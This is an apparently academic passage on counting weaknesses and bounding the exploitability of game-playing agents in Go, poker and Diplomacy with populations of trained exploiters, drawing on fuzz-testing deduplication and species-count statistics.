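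Overlapping faults can also leave no clear count of weaknesses. Exploits A and B may pass the test, and so may B and C, while A and C fail it. The table of win rates is then more informative than any single number.

### How software testers count bugs

Software testers face the same problem when they use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to a program and records which crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so testers use automatic rules to remove duplicates.

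Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked two of these rules against real repairs. They ran two fuzzers on an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes the names inside compiled C++ programs readable, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built all 812 later versions of the tool, ran every input on each version, and grouped the inputs by the change that stopped them from crashing it. Nine bugs accounted for all the inputs except about a hundred that no clear repair had stopped.

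One automatic rule treats a crash as new if the program took a sufficiently new route through its code. It counted 57,044 crashes as different, more than 6,300 times the number of bugs. The other rule makes a fingerprint, called a stack hash, from the last few functions the program entered before it crashed. It produced 595 fingerprints, 66 times the number of bugs.

The fingerprints also merged separate bugs, with about 16% of them appearing with more than one bug. One of the nine bugs caused only two crashes, and both had fingerprints that other bugs shared, so a tester who removed duplicates this way could have thrown out the only evidence of it. Making the fingerprints more detailed reduces merging but increases overcounting. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a coarse type that uses only function names and tends to group unlike crashes, and a finer type that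 adds line numbers. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that both overcounting and merging still affect tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

An inflated count can even change which method looks better. One of the two fuzzers found many more supposedly unique crashes than the other, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. But it found only slightly more actual bugs per run, which could be due to chance. Comparing one exploiter with many could go wrong in the same way, because novelty pressure rewards variations whether or not they use a new weakness.

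### When a repair hides a fault

A program can stop crashing even though the bug remains. Klees and colleagues therefore added checks that report memory errors whether or not the program crashes, and counted any such report as a crash. They also read each code change that stopped a crash to see whether it fixed several bugs at once, and split one large change into five separate fixes.

Game-playing agents need similar precautions. For example, a Go program hardened against a cyclic attack might learn to avoid building rings but still misjudge any ring it has. Another exploiter could then win by getting it to build one in some other way. If the developer can see the agent's estimate of who is winning, she can check it in positions from just before the ring is captured. If the estimate still favors the agent, the hardening hasn't corrected how it judges rings.

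A researcher who wants to know whether two exploits share a weakness also has to repair them one at a time. KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and cyclic exploiters to the program's training together, so nobody can tell whether one set alone would have stopped both exploits.

Hardening can also change the agent elsewhere, because further training can alter every weight in a neural network, whereas a programmer's patch usually alters a few lines. After nine rounds of hardening, version 9 was slightly weaker at ordinary Go than the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. An exploit may fail against a hardened agent only because the agent now plays different openings and never reaches the trap. To check, the developer can give an unhardened copy the same amount of training in ordinary self-play. If that also stops the exploit, she has no reason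 to credit the hardening.

Experiments on other neural networks suggest that fixing some failures often only partly fixes others. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped the inputs that an image classifier got wrong into clusters of similar failures. The researchers retrained the classifier on its original data plus 85% of one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. Testing on failures left out of retraining shows whether the network has learned more than the examples it saw. A developer could likewise hold back some of an exploiter's games when retraining the agent.

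*GIST* (2023) gives figures for the same kind of check. After retraining on one cluster, one image classifier got 74% to 100% of that cluster right, depending on the cluster, but only 7% to 10% of the others. The separation was much less clear for text models. In one case, retraining raised accuracy to 100% on the chosen cluster and to 55% on the others. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) also found that retraining helped the chosen cluster more than the rest, and concluded that each cluster is a distinct fault. Such a gap proves only that the clusters do not overlap completely. Whether they count as one fault or two depends on how much improvement the researcher requires, so she should report the percentages as well as the count.

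### One idea or many rings

The cyclic attacks are hard to count because a person sees one idea in them, while KataGo had to learn each form separately. Each repair failed to stop the next exploiter, but this is weak evidence for nine separate weaknesses, because each new exploiter had trained against the latest repair, which favoured whatever still worked. It is also unknown what hardening against a late exploiter alone would have done to an early one, because each version was a further-trained copy of the one before and its training data still included games against all the earlier exploiters.

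One result does suggest a shared fault. Tseng and colleagues tested their hardened versions of KataGo against a cyclic exploiter that had trained on the December 2023 network and that none of these versions had met in training. The versions became steadily better at beating it up to version 4, then stopped improving. Training against some cyclic attacks evidently helped KataGo against others up to that point.

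A proper repair test would harden nine copies of the original network, each against a different exploiter, and then play every exploiter against every copy. The first round of hardening took 61 GPU-days, so nine similar runs would take about 550, roughly a tenth of what Tseng and colleagues used to train the exploiters. Until someone runs this test, the clearest description of KataGo's known faults is three families (passing, cyclic and gift), with many variants of the cyclic attack.

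### Choosing a rule

Finding a lower bound on exploitability requires none of these rules, because only the best exploiter's score matters. Descriptors suit a search that compares thousands of exploits as it runs, since they take little compute and an occasional mistake only makes the search less efficient. Results against a panel are more useful for choosing varied training opponents, because that choice depends on which agents an exploiter beats, not why it beats them. A developer who wants to write a rule that blocks an exploit, or warn users about it, needs an expert's description.

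The repair test is the best of the four for counting weaknesses, and especially for comparing two search methods by how many they find, because it measures how much repair work is left. It also takes the most computation. Ten exploits require ten hardening runs and a hundred pairings, before any repeats with new seeds. The developer can reduce this by grouping exploits with similar descriptors and testing one from each group. She should keep the groups narrow, even if splitting one weakness in two adds a hardening run, because merging two weaknesses may leave one unrepaired.

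## Does a population raise the lower bound on exploitability?

A tenth exploiter raises the lower bound on exploitability if it wins more often than each of the first nine. It can also raise the bound if it wins in situations where they lose, because the tester can then combine them into one stronger exploiter. If it does neither, the bound stays the same.

### The best exploiter sets the bound

Suppose a tester has trained exploiters e₁ to eₖ against target agent t. Each score gives a lower bound, so the highest score gives the best one:

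max over i of u(eᵢ, t) − v ≤ exploitability of t.

A new exploiter can raise this maximum or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it.

Playing the exploiters in random rotation does not help. If the tester picks exploiter i with probability wᵢ before each game, the average score is

w₁u(e₁, t) + … + wₖu(eₖ, t),

and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. For example, choosing equally between exploiters that win 70% and 60% of their games gives 65%. Unpredictability would be worth something against an opponent that adapts, but a frozen target agent does not.

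The maximum can also include players that nobody trained as exploiters, such as a copy of the target agent, which needs no further training and scores 50% in an even game. A trained exploiter that wins less than half its games therefore does not raise the bound.

For example, in the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents that differed in how their networks learned to judge positions, and trained an exploiter against each. The exploiters won roughly 20% of games against the first agent and 40% against the second, and the researchers describe the first as less exploitable. But both rates are below the 50% that a copy of the target would win on average. When the two agents played each other, the second won about 77% of the games. The second agent was therefore a much better exploiter of the first than the trained exploiter was, and the first agent's exploitability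 is at least 27 percentage points if each agent played Black in half the games.

They then trained an exploiter through a curriculum, starting with an opponent that looked at one simulated continuation per move and ending with one that looked at 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%. Changing the training method therefore raised the lower bound on exploitability from zero to about 40 points.

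### How much extra runs add

Consider again the target agent with three weaknesses, which a single run finds with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose the exploits that use them win 60%, 75% and 95% of games. The best of k runs wins only 60% if every run finds the first weakness, which happens with probability 0.90^k. It wins at most 75% if no run finds the third, which has probability 0.98^k. The expected best win rate is therefore

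0.60 × 0.90^k + 0.75 × (0.98^k − 0.90^k) + 0.95 × (1 − 0.98^k).

This is 0.62 for one run and 0.73 for ten. The table compares this case with two others. In one, the order is reversed, so the easiest weakness to find is also the most serious. In the other, all three exploits win 60% of games.

| Number of runs | Weaknesses found | Best win rate, rarest exploit strongest | Best win rate, commonest exploit strongest | Best win rate, all exploits equal |
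|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 62% | 93% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.44 | 68% | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 73% | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 2.62 | 88% | 95% | 60% |

All three cases turn up the same number of weaknesses, but the bound rises substantially only in the first. When the exploits are equally effective, fifty runs give a much longer list of weaknesses than one run but exactly the same bound.

These are averages, and a single tester may do worse. In the first case, there is a 35% chance that the best win rate from ten runs is 60% or lower, a 47% chance that it is 75%, and an 18% chance that it is 95%. The figures also assume that the tester knows each exploiter's true win rate. If she estimates the win rates from a limited number of games, the highest estimate tends to be too high.

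Go looks most like the first case, since the cyclic attack was harder to find than the passing attack but worked against much deeper search. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because training favours exploits that win often as well as those that are easy to find, so the first exploit it finds may already be the strongest.

### Combining exploiters

The maximum is the score of a single exploiter, but a tester can sometimes do better by using different exploiters in different situations. Suppose exploiter A wins 80% of its games as Black and 40% as White, while exploiter B wins 30% as Black and 70% as White. If each plays both colours equally often, A averages 60% and B averages 50%. An exploiter that plays like A as Black and like B as White averages 75%.

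The combined exploiter is a legitimate policy because every player knows which colour it has. Its 75% is therefore a valid lower bound, which puts exploitability at 25 points or more, while A alone gives only 10. A tester who looked only at averages would have discarded B, because its average is lower than A's. The higher bound requires no further training, only a record of results by seat. Researchers who report NashConv already get this improvement if they choose the best exploiter separately for each seat.

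The same idea works during a game. Suppose A is good at reaching a crowded middle game and wins 60% of games from there, but B wins 90% from the same positions. An exploiter that plays as A until it reaches one of these positions and then switches to B wins more often than A, even if B rarely reaches them on its own.

A general rule for switching comes from Barreto and colleagues, who published it in 2017 and call it generalised policy improvement. For each exploiter i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected final score if the next action in situation s is a and exploiter i plays the rest of the game. In every situation, the combined exploiter chooses the action with the highest value of

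max over i of Qᵢ(s, a).

In any situation, it then scores at least as much on average as every member of the population would from there.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At its last decision, the combined exploiter picks the action with the highest expected score, so no member can do better. If the claim holds for every decision after a given one, it holds for that one too. The chosen action, followed by play from whichever member is best after it, scores at least as much as any member would from that point. The combined exploiter keeps playing instead of handing over to that member, but this doesn't lower its score, because the claim holds for the later decisions. Repeating this step back to the first decision covers the whole game.

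Three conditions matter here. The target agent must stay frozen, and the values Qᵢ must be exact. The situation s must also include everything that affects the target's later play, including earlier moves if the target has memory of them.

The last condition almost never holds in a large game. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the combined exploiter can fall short of the guarantee by up to 2ε at each decision, or 2εH over H decisions. With 100 decisions and errors of up to 0.01, the shortfall can reach 2, the entire range of scores on a scale from −1 to +1. The guarantee then rules out no score, although the combined exploiter may still play well. Errors are likely to be worst just after a switch, because B may never have trained on the positions that A reaches.

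None of this weakens the lower bound, because the tester can play the combined exploiter against the target agent and measure its score. If it scores worse than A, she keeps A.

Some of the gain may also come from the rule's one-step search rather than from the population. Under the rule, even a single exploiter uses its own estimates to look one action ahead, which can improve its play. To find out what the other members contribute, a researcher should compare the combined exploiter with the best member using the same one-step search.

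### Hidden cards

A combined exploiter may switch between its component exploiters using only information that a player in its position would have. For example, in one simple game, the target agent receives a red or a black card, each half the time, and the exploiter wins by naming the colour. Exploiter A always names red and exploiter B always names black, so each wins 50% of games. Choosing between them by looking at the hidden card would win every game, but 100% would be a false lower bound because a real exploiter cannot see the card and the best response wins only 50%.

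A tester can make this mistake by accident. Poker researchers sometimes deal the same cards to several players to reduce the effect of luck. If the tester plays both exploiters on each deal and counts only the better result, she has in effect chosen between them after seeing the hidden cards.

An exploiter may still infer what the target agent probably holds. Before each decision, the exploiter of Timbers and colleagues calculates the probability of every possible hidden hand from the target's actions so far and its policy, which gives the probability of each action with each hand. If the target bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, and both kinds are equally common, then a hand it bets with is strong with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. This calculation requires access to the target's policy, which an outside tester may lack, but not to its cards. When hands are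 hidden, the values Qᵢ must likewise be averages over all the hands the target might hold.

### One long run or several short ones

So far, each extra exploiter has come with its own extra compute. A tester with a fixed budget has to decide whether to divide it. Let F(T) be the probability that a run of length T finds a particular exploit. One run that uses the whole budget succeeds with probability F(T), while at least one of k shorter, independent runs succeeds with probability

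1 − (1 − F(T/k))^k.

Whether one long run or several shorter runs have the better chance of success depends on how long successful runs take. Suppose no run succeeds in its first 15 GPU-days, half succeed by 20 GPU-days, and the rest are stuck and never will. With a budget of 100 GPU-days, one long run has a 50% chance of success. Five runs of 20 GPU-days have a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, because each is long enough to succeed and a stuck run wastes only 20 GPU-days. Ten runs of 10 GPU-days have no chance, because they all end before any run could succeed.

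The table adds two other patterns. In the steady pattern, a run that has not yet succeeded has a 1% chance of succeeding each day. In the slow pattern, no run succeeds in its first 60 days, but 90% succeed by day 100.

| Division of 100 GPU-days | Runs get stuck early | Steady chance | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 100 | 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 2 runs of 50 | 75% | 63% | 0% |
| 5 runs of 20 | 97% | 63% | 0% |
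| 10 runs of 10 | 0% | 63% | 0% |

If a run has a constant 1% chance of success at each step, dividing a budget of T steps equally among k runs makes no difference, because the chance that every run fails is (0.99^(T/k))^k = 0.99^T. Several runs are better only if a run becomes less likely to succeed at each step the longer it goes without success.

Both dangers are real in Go. Some of the exploiters trained against hardened versions of KataGo apparently got stuck refining a weak attack, which is a reason to start fresh runs. But the original cyclic exploiter was not yet using the cyclic attack after 164 of its 2,223 GPU-days of training. If that compute had been split into 13 runs of about 170 GPU-days each, perhaps none of them would have found the cyclic attack.

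A tester rarely knows F in advance, but she can estimate it from the training curves of runs she already has. If five of ten long runs succeeded by day 20, F(20) is about 0.5, and the same curves give estimates for every other length. This works only if the planned length of a run did not affect its training, as it would if a curriculum moved to harder opponents on a timetable fixed by that length.

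The formula also assumes independent runs. If all five runs start from the same copy, and their success depends entirely on that copy, they succeed or fail together and the chance of success stays at 50%. Success is also rarely all or nothing. The lower bound depends on the expected win rate of the best run, so a long run that turns a 60% exploit into a 90% one may raise it more than several short runs that each find a different 60% exploit.

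### Two kinds of exploiter at the poker table

Poker offers a direct test of whether dissimilar exploiters make up for each other's failures, because the true exploitability of some simple players is known. Timbers and colleagues compared their own trained exploiter with local best response, a search by Lisý and Bowling that looks one action ahead. Unlike the trained exploiter, local best response estimates an action's value by assuming that both players will then check or call until the end of the hand. The *OpenHoldem* benchmark by Li and colleagues also describes a local best response and a trained exploiter as ways to evaluate poker agents.

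The table gives their results for limit hold'em, as winnings added over the two seats in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Target agent | Local best response | Trained exploiter | True value | Share of true value, better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 | 99% |
| Plays at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 | 90% |

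The search does well against the player that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is then correct. The random player often folds or raises, which makes the assumption wrong, and the search recovers only 65% of the true value, while the trained exploiter recovers 90%.

Adding the trained exploiter to the search would raise the lower bound on the random player by 40%, but the search would add almost nothing to what the trained exploiter finds alone. The search does better only against the player that always calls, by 40 thousandths of a big blind, and its results have a standard error of up to 30 thousandths. These three players are also far simpler than any agent a developer would want to test.

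Results against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, suggest the opposite. Timbers and colleagues attacked it with the trained exploiter and compared the exploiter's winnings with those that Lisý and Bowling had reported for several versions of the search. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Exploiter | Actions allowed | Winnings against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fold or call | 522 |
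| Search | 56 bets | 763 |
| Search, no bets in the first two rounds | 56 bets | 3,763 |
| Search, no bets in the first two rounds | Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | 4,020 |
| Trained exploiter | Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | 1,259 |

The trained exploiter does better than the unrestricted search but wins less than a third as much as the best restricted version of the search. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained exploiter played a reconstruction of Slumbot and the search played the original.

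The four versions of the search did play the same program, Slumbot, and the best won nearly eight times as much as the worst. Running only the first version would have shown that Slumbot could lose 522, which is less than the 750 lost by a player who folds every hand. The fourth version showed that Slumbot can lose more than five times as much as that player. The four versions differ only in their settings, so this is a clear case in which a varied population raises the bound. Repeating the first version with new random seeds would not have done the same, because it was limited by the actions it could take.

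Against weaker or smaller opponents, a population may raise the bound only slightly. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against near-perfect but still flawed agents in seven small games, all versions of a bidding card game or a chase across a map, where exploitability can be computed exactly. A single exploiter recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true value, so even an unlimited population could have raised the bound by at most about 5%.

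None of these poker comparisons holds compute constant. Timbers and colleagues used about 128 specialised chips to play an exploiter's training games and four more to train its network, while the search needs no training and little code. It makes sense to try many settings of the search first and then use the remaining compute for training.

### Rankings that change with the exploiter

A weak exploiter can also mislead testers about which of several agents is the most robust. The clearest example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. Players write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously, and a unit often needs support from another player's unit to succeed. The experiments here use the version without negotiation, where players can cooperate only through their moves.

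A seven-player game has no fixed value to subtract from the exploiter's score, so researchers put one exploiter in a game with six copies of the target agent. A seventh copy in the exploiter's place would score one seventh on average, or 14.3%. The amount by which the exploiter's average score exceeds 14.3% is a lower bound on how much one player can gain by switching from the target's policy while the other six keep using it.

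*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) tested agents from three training methods. In IBR, the agent learns to beat its latest version. In FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, it learns to beat an average of its earlier versions.

Their exploiters need no training of their own. On each turn, an exploiter considers a set of candidate moves and samples what the six copies might do. A value network estimates each player's chances in the resulting positions, and the exploiter plays the candidate with the best average estimate. The neutral exploiter takes its candidates from a network that imitates human players, and its value network from a separate training run. The informed exploiter takes candidates from both the imitation network and the target agent, and uses the target's value network.

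The table shows how far each exploiter scored above 14.3%, in percentage points, depending on how many times it sampled the six copies' moves.

| Target agent | Neutral, 1 sample | Neutral, 4 samples | Informed, 1 sample | Informed, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.8 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 34.1 |
| FPPI-1 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| FPPI-2 | 2.1 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 41.1 |

With four samples, the neutral exploiter makes FPPI-1 look by far the most exploitable agent, and FPPI-2 about as robust as IBR. The informed exploiter makes FPPI-2 look the most exploitable. The error margins of its two highest results almost touch, so this ranking is less certain than the neutral exploiter's, but FPPI-2 certainly no longer has a large advantage over FPPI-1. The paper shows each agent at the level of randomness where the exploiter gained most, so the two exploiters may have faced slightly different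 versions of the same agent.

One possible explanation is that the informed exploiter benefits from a good value network in its target. FPPI-2 was the strongest of the three agents in ordinary play and may well have had the most accurate estimates, which the exploiter used against it. Anthony and colleagues prefer the neutral exploiter for comparing agents because its quality does not depend on the target's value network. But they warn that an agent can resist it without playing well. For example, six copies of an agent could follow a fixed script and unite against any player who departs from it.

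The choice of exploiter also affected whether training seemed to help. During training, the neutral exploiter's gains fell, while the strongest exploiter's hardly changed. A developer who used only the neutral exploiter would have reported steady progress in robustness.

At the same number of samples, the informed exploiter gained more than the other exploiter against all three agents, so the other exploiter adds nothing to the lower bound. The two considered similar numbers of candidate moves, so extra compute is unlikely to explain the gap. The informed exploiter resembles a combined exploiter because it chooses each turn among moves proposed by two different policies. But it also uses a different value network, so the experiment does not show how much the mixture of moves contributed.

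### Human experts as exploiters

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used people as well as programs to test two of their own agents. The blueprint is a network that imitates human players. SearchBot adds a search of the current turn for a set of moves that no player would want to change.

The human exploiters finished first and second in the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, widely regarded as the world championship. Between them they played 35 games against six copies of each agent. They scored 22.5% against the blueprint, 8 points above an even share. An exploiter that started as a copy of the blueprint and trained against it by reinforcement learning scored at least 54%, or 40 points above an even share. Adding the experts to the population would therefore not raise the bound on the blueprint. However, the experts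 had only a few games to learn from, and 35 games leave a wide margin of error.

The 54% is the average of six training runs, so the best of the six would give a bound at least as high. Plotting the six curves separately would help readers judge whether fewer, longer runs would have been a better use of the compute.

Gray and colleagues built a simple search program that assumes everyone else will play like the blueprint and chooses its best move for the current turn. It scored higher still, at 69.3%, but against a version of the blueprint that played with little randomness. The humans and the trained exploiter had faced a more random version, which the researchers chose because it is harder to exploit. The two scores therefore bound the exploitability of two different policies, and the tester should not take their maximum.

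Against SearchBot, the human experts scored 5.7% and the simple search scored 11.1%. Both are below the 14.3% that a copy of SearchBot would get, so neither gives a useful bound. These scores don't show that SearchBot is nearly unbeatable, however. The simple search assumes that its opponents play like the blueprint, so it never adapted to SearchBot, and SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against because it takes at least a minute per turn.

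Gray and colleagues instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot and an exploiter to beat the imitation. The exploiter scored at least 42%, which is a lower bound for the imitation only. The researchers think SearchBot itself is almost certainly much less exploitable, which is plausible because the imitation is a weaker player. The exploiter could still be a useful member of the population if someone played it against SearchBot. A few dozen games would be slow but take far less compute than training, and any score clearly above 14.3% would give the first useful bound for SearchBot.

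### More attempts or a different search

All these exploiters depend on considering the right moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a two-player version of Diplomacy. France holds a strong position, but exactly two of Austria's possible moves would dislodge a key French unit. Austria has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking one of them at random.

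An exploiter that samples 1,000 random moves in this position has a 0.1% chance of including one of the two. With a population of 1,000 such exploiters, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%, but this takes a thousand times the compute. Bakhtin and colleagues faced the same problem when training their agent, which had to discover good moves without human examples. They started from moves that already looked good, picked a place on the map, and changed the orders of the units around it. This worked better than sampling whole moves at random, because a small change to a good move is much more likely to produce another good one.

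Their results also suggest that exploiters can share a blind spot if they all start from human play. Agents trained on human games did extremely badly in the seven-player game when the other six players were copies of an agent trained entirely by self-play. The self-play agent also did poorly when it played alone against six human-trained agents. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two groups learned incompatible ways of playing. An exploiter that starts by imitating humans might therefore fail against the self-play agent because it begins with the wrong habits, and a hundred more from the same starting point could easily fail for the same reason.

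## How should the results of many exploiters be combined and reported?

A tester who trains twenty exploiters ends up with twenty win rates, thousands of games and perhaps several kinds of exploit. How she should summarise them depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| How badly can the agent be beaten? | The best exploiter's score, with a margin of error |
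| How reliably does the method find exploits? | Every run's score, including the runs that failed |
| Do the exploits work on other versions of the agent? | The whole payoff matrix |
| What should the developer repair first? | A list of weaknesses, with the severity and repair cost of each |

### Averages and maximums

Suppose one exploiter wins 80% of its games and nine others win 50%. The best exploiter's result gives a lower bound on exploitability of 30 percentage points. The average win rate is 53%, which gives a bound of only 3 points. The average is still a valid lower bound, because the tester could achieve it by picking an exploiter at random before each game. But it understates the weakness she found, and it falls whenever she adds a below-average exploiter, so more testing can make the agent look safer.

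*Reinforcement Learning* reports averages of this kind. Against one Street Fighter policy trained in a league, exploiters playing on the left had an average success rate of 0.94 across three seeds, with a spread of 0.05. Given that average and spread, the best of the three must have reached about 0.97 or higher. If all three faced the same frozen policy, 0.97 is a better bound than 0.94.

The average is more useful for describing the search method. Someone who plans a single run with the method in the first example should expect a win rate of about 53%, with only a one in ten chance of getting the 80% exploiter. An average and standard deviation are still a poor substitute for the ten scores, because ten exploiters spread evenly around 53% could have the same two numbers but would suggest that the method behaves quite differently.

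In papers, "seeds" often refers either to several exploiters trained against one frozen agent or to several training runs of the agent itself, so researchers should state which they mean. To judge a method of training agents, they should take the best exploiter's result against each agent, then report the average and spread of those results across agents.

The worst case can vary much more between training runs than the average does, so reporting only the average can hide differences in robustness. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained a team of route-finding agents three times and attacked each team by distorting what its members observed. The three teams' average success rates under attack were 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but their success rates in the worst of the tested conditions were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

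A payoff matrix needs less condensing. The highest score in a row gives the bound for that version of the agent, and a column shows how many versions one exploit works against. Reporting only the diagonal, where each exploiter plays the version it trained on, leaves out both.

### Why the best measured score is too high

The maximum tends to overstate exploitability because the exploiter with the highest measured score is often partly lucky. Suppose ten exploiters each truly win 50% of their games, and each plays 100 test games. The standard deviation of each measured win rate is 5 points. The highest of ten such results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the best exploiter will appear to win about 58%, and the tester would report 8 points of exploitability when she has found none.

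The table shows the expected best score when every exploiter truly wins 50%.

| Exploiters compared | 100 games each | 1,000 games each | 10,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 51.1% |

The error is smaller if one exploiter is clearly better than the rest, because the tester would then choose it whether or not it was lucky. The error is largest when the exploiters are about equally good, which is common when separate runs find the same exploit.

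An ordinary margin of error does not solve this. A 95% confidence limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of ten independent limits is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester who chooses the highest score tends to choose one whose limit is wrong.

### Fresh games or a wider margin

The simplest remedy is to choose the best exploiter, then play it in new games with new random seeds and count only the new result. The exploiter's luck in the first games does not carry over, so an ordinary margin of error is enough. The tester has to report the new result even if it is disappointing.

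The other remedy keeps the original games and widens the margin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If an exploiter plays n independent games and each game scores between 0 and 1, the chance that its measured win rate is too high by m or more is at most exp(−2nm²). With k exploiters, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most k times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

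m = √( ln(k / 0.05) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 games each, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one exploiter, 5.1 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. If the best of ten exploiters won 58% of its games, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that its true win rate is at least 52.9%. The claim holds however she chose that exploiter, because the margin covers all ten at once.

Replaying usually gives a tighter bound for the same number of games. Suppose she can run 10,000 games. If she gives each of ten exploiters 1,000 games and widens the margin, the result is a margin of 5.1 points. If she gives each exploiter 500 games and the winner another 5,000, the margin is 1.7 points. The shorter first round makes her slightly more likely to pick the second-best exploiter, but the bound will still be valid. Widening the margin is useful when nobody can play more games, as with the two human Diplomacy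 champions who played 35 games against each agent.

The number k has to include every result the tester might have reported, including those from abandoned settings, discarded runs and copies saved during training. Dewey and colleagues tested their exploiters against Solly every 5,000 steps, with 1,000 rounds for each seat. Over a million steps, this gives 200 results per exploiter. A tester who picked the best of 200 win rates measured this way would need a margin of 6.4 points. Dewey and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the average of the latest ten tests, so no single lucky test could decide the result. That average may be slightly below the best saved copy's score, but it doesn't require choosing a copy after seeing its score.

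### Combining different kinds of exploiter

Some recent papers do report a maximum over different kinds of exploiter. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) measured how much one agent could gain by departing from the common policy in games with up to 10,000 similar agents. They trained two exploiters with different reinforcement learning algorithms and built a third that looks one step ahead, allowing each 50,000 games of training. They reported the highest score, averaged over 1,000 test games, as a lower bound.

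The two weaker exploiters reached at least 97% of the strongest one's result on two of the benchmarks, and at least 94% on the third. This agreement makes it less likely that one algorithm failed. The paper calls the result "a tight lower bound", but agreement cannot establish that the bound is tight, because all three exploiters could have missed the same better strategy. Choosing the best of only three adds little bias, about 0.85 standard errors on average, even if all three are equally good.

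*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) shows how much a second kind of exploiter can change the result. In its game, six agents share a resource, and each agent claims it or yields at every step. A lone claimer gets everything, while several claimers waste a fixed share and split the rest. If nobody claims, the resource goes to the agent with the least. Savcı trained a team to share fairly, froze it, and replaced one member with a selfish agent. The score is the selfish agent's share of everything handed out, divided by its fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything.

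He used two selfish agents: a trained exploiter, and a fixed script that always claims.

| Share wasted when several agents claim | Trained exploiter | Script that always claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 3.93 |

The trained exploiter's results alone suggest that the team is most robust when 90% is wasted, but the script's results show that it is weakest there. The trained exploiter had learned that the team responds to claims by claiming too, so it hardly claimed until the last quarter of the game. The script ignored the response and took far more. The two columns come from separate training runs of the team, but Savcı reports that the trained exploiter's results in the later runs agreed with the earlier ones. When he compared this team with rivals that had the same adversarial training, he reported the worse of the two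 results for each, averaged over five training runs.

Savcı also plots every run for some comparisons, which matters because one rival training method often produced either of two outcomes, and the average score represents neither. With 50% waste, most of the teams trained this way let the selfish agent take nearly everything (a score of about 5.9), and a minority held it to exactly 1.0.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* also compared one attack with several. Its attacks adjust an observation step by step from a random starting point, and it reran them from five starting points instead of one. Keeping the worst of the five results lowered the defended team's success rate by another 3 to 8 points. The main results use one starting point, to stay comparable with earlier work, and the five-start results appear as a separate check. The paper describes the defended team's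 advantage over an undefended team as an order of magnitude larger than this drop, but that isn't true at the weaker of the two attack strengths, where the advantage was 10 points. The defended team still did better, but its success rate in the main results is several points too high.

### Estimating what no run has found

A list of weaknesses is more useful if it indicates how complete it is. Böhme, who compares software testing to counting species in a rainforest, argues that the rare species in a sample contain most of the information about the species still missing. If nearly every weakness has turned up many times, there are probably few left that the same method could easily find, but there are probably more if many have turned up only once.

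Suppose 20 independent runs find five weaknesses, 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. Let f₁ be the number of weaknesses found exactly once, here 2, and f₂ the number found exactly twice, here 1. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new weakness is

f₁ / n = 2 / 20 = 10%.

This works because any of the 20 runs could have come last. A run in that position would have found something new only if no other run had found the same weakness, which is true of 2 of the 20 runs.

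Chao1, an estimate named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of weaknesses, including those not yet found. If the runs have found S so far, it is

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 5 + 4 / 2 = 7.

Böhme multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which lowers the result to 6.9. A bias-corrected version is

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 5 + 2 / 4 = 5.5.

This version also works when no weakness has turned up exactly twice. The difference between 7 and 5.5 suggests that 20 runs are too few for a precise answer. The true number could also be higher than either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine learning systems, describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound.

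The same counts can help to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a formula for the number of new species that m further tests should find:

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))^m],

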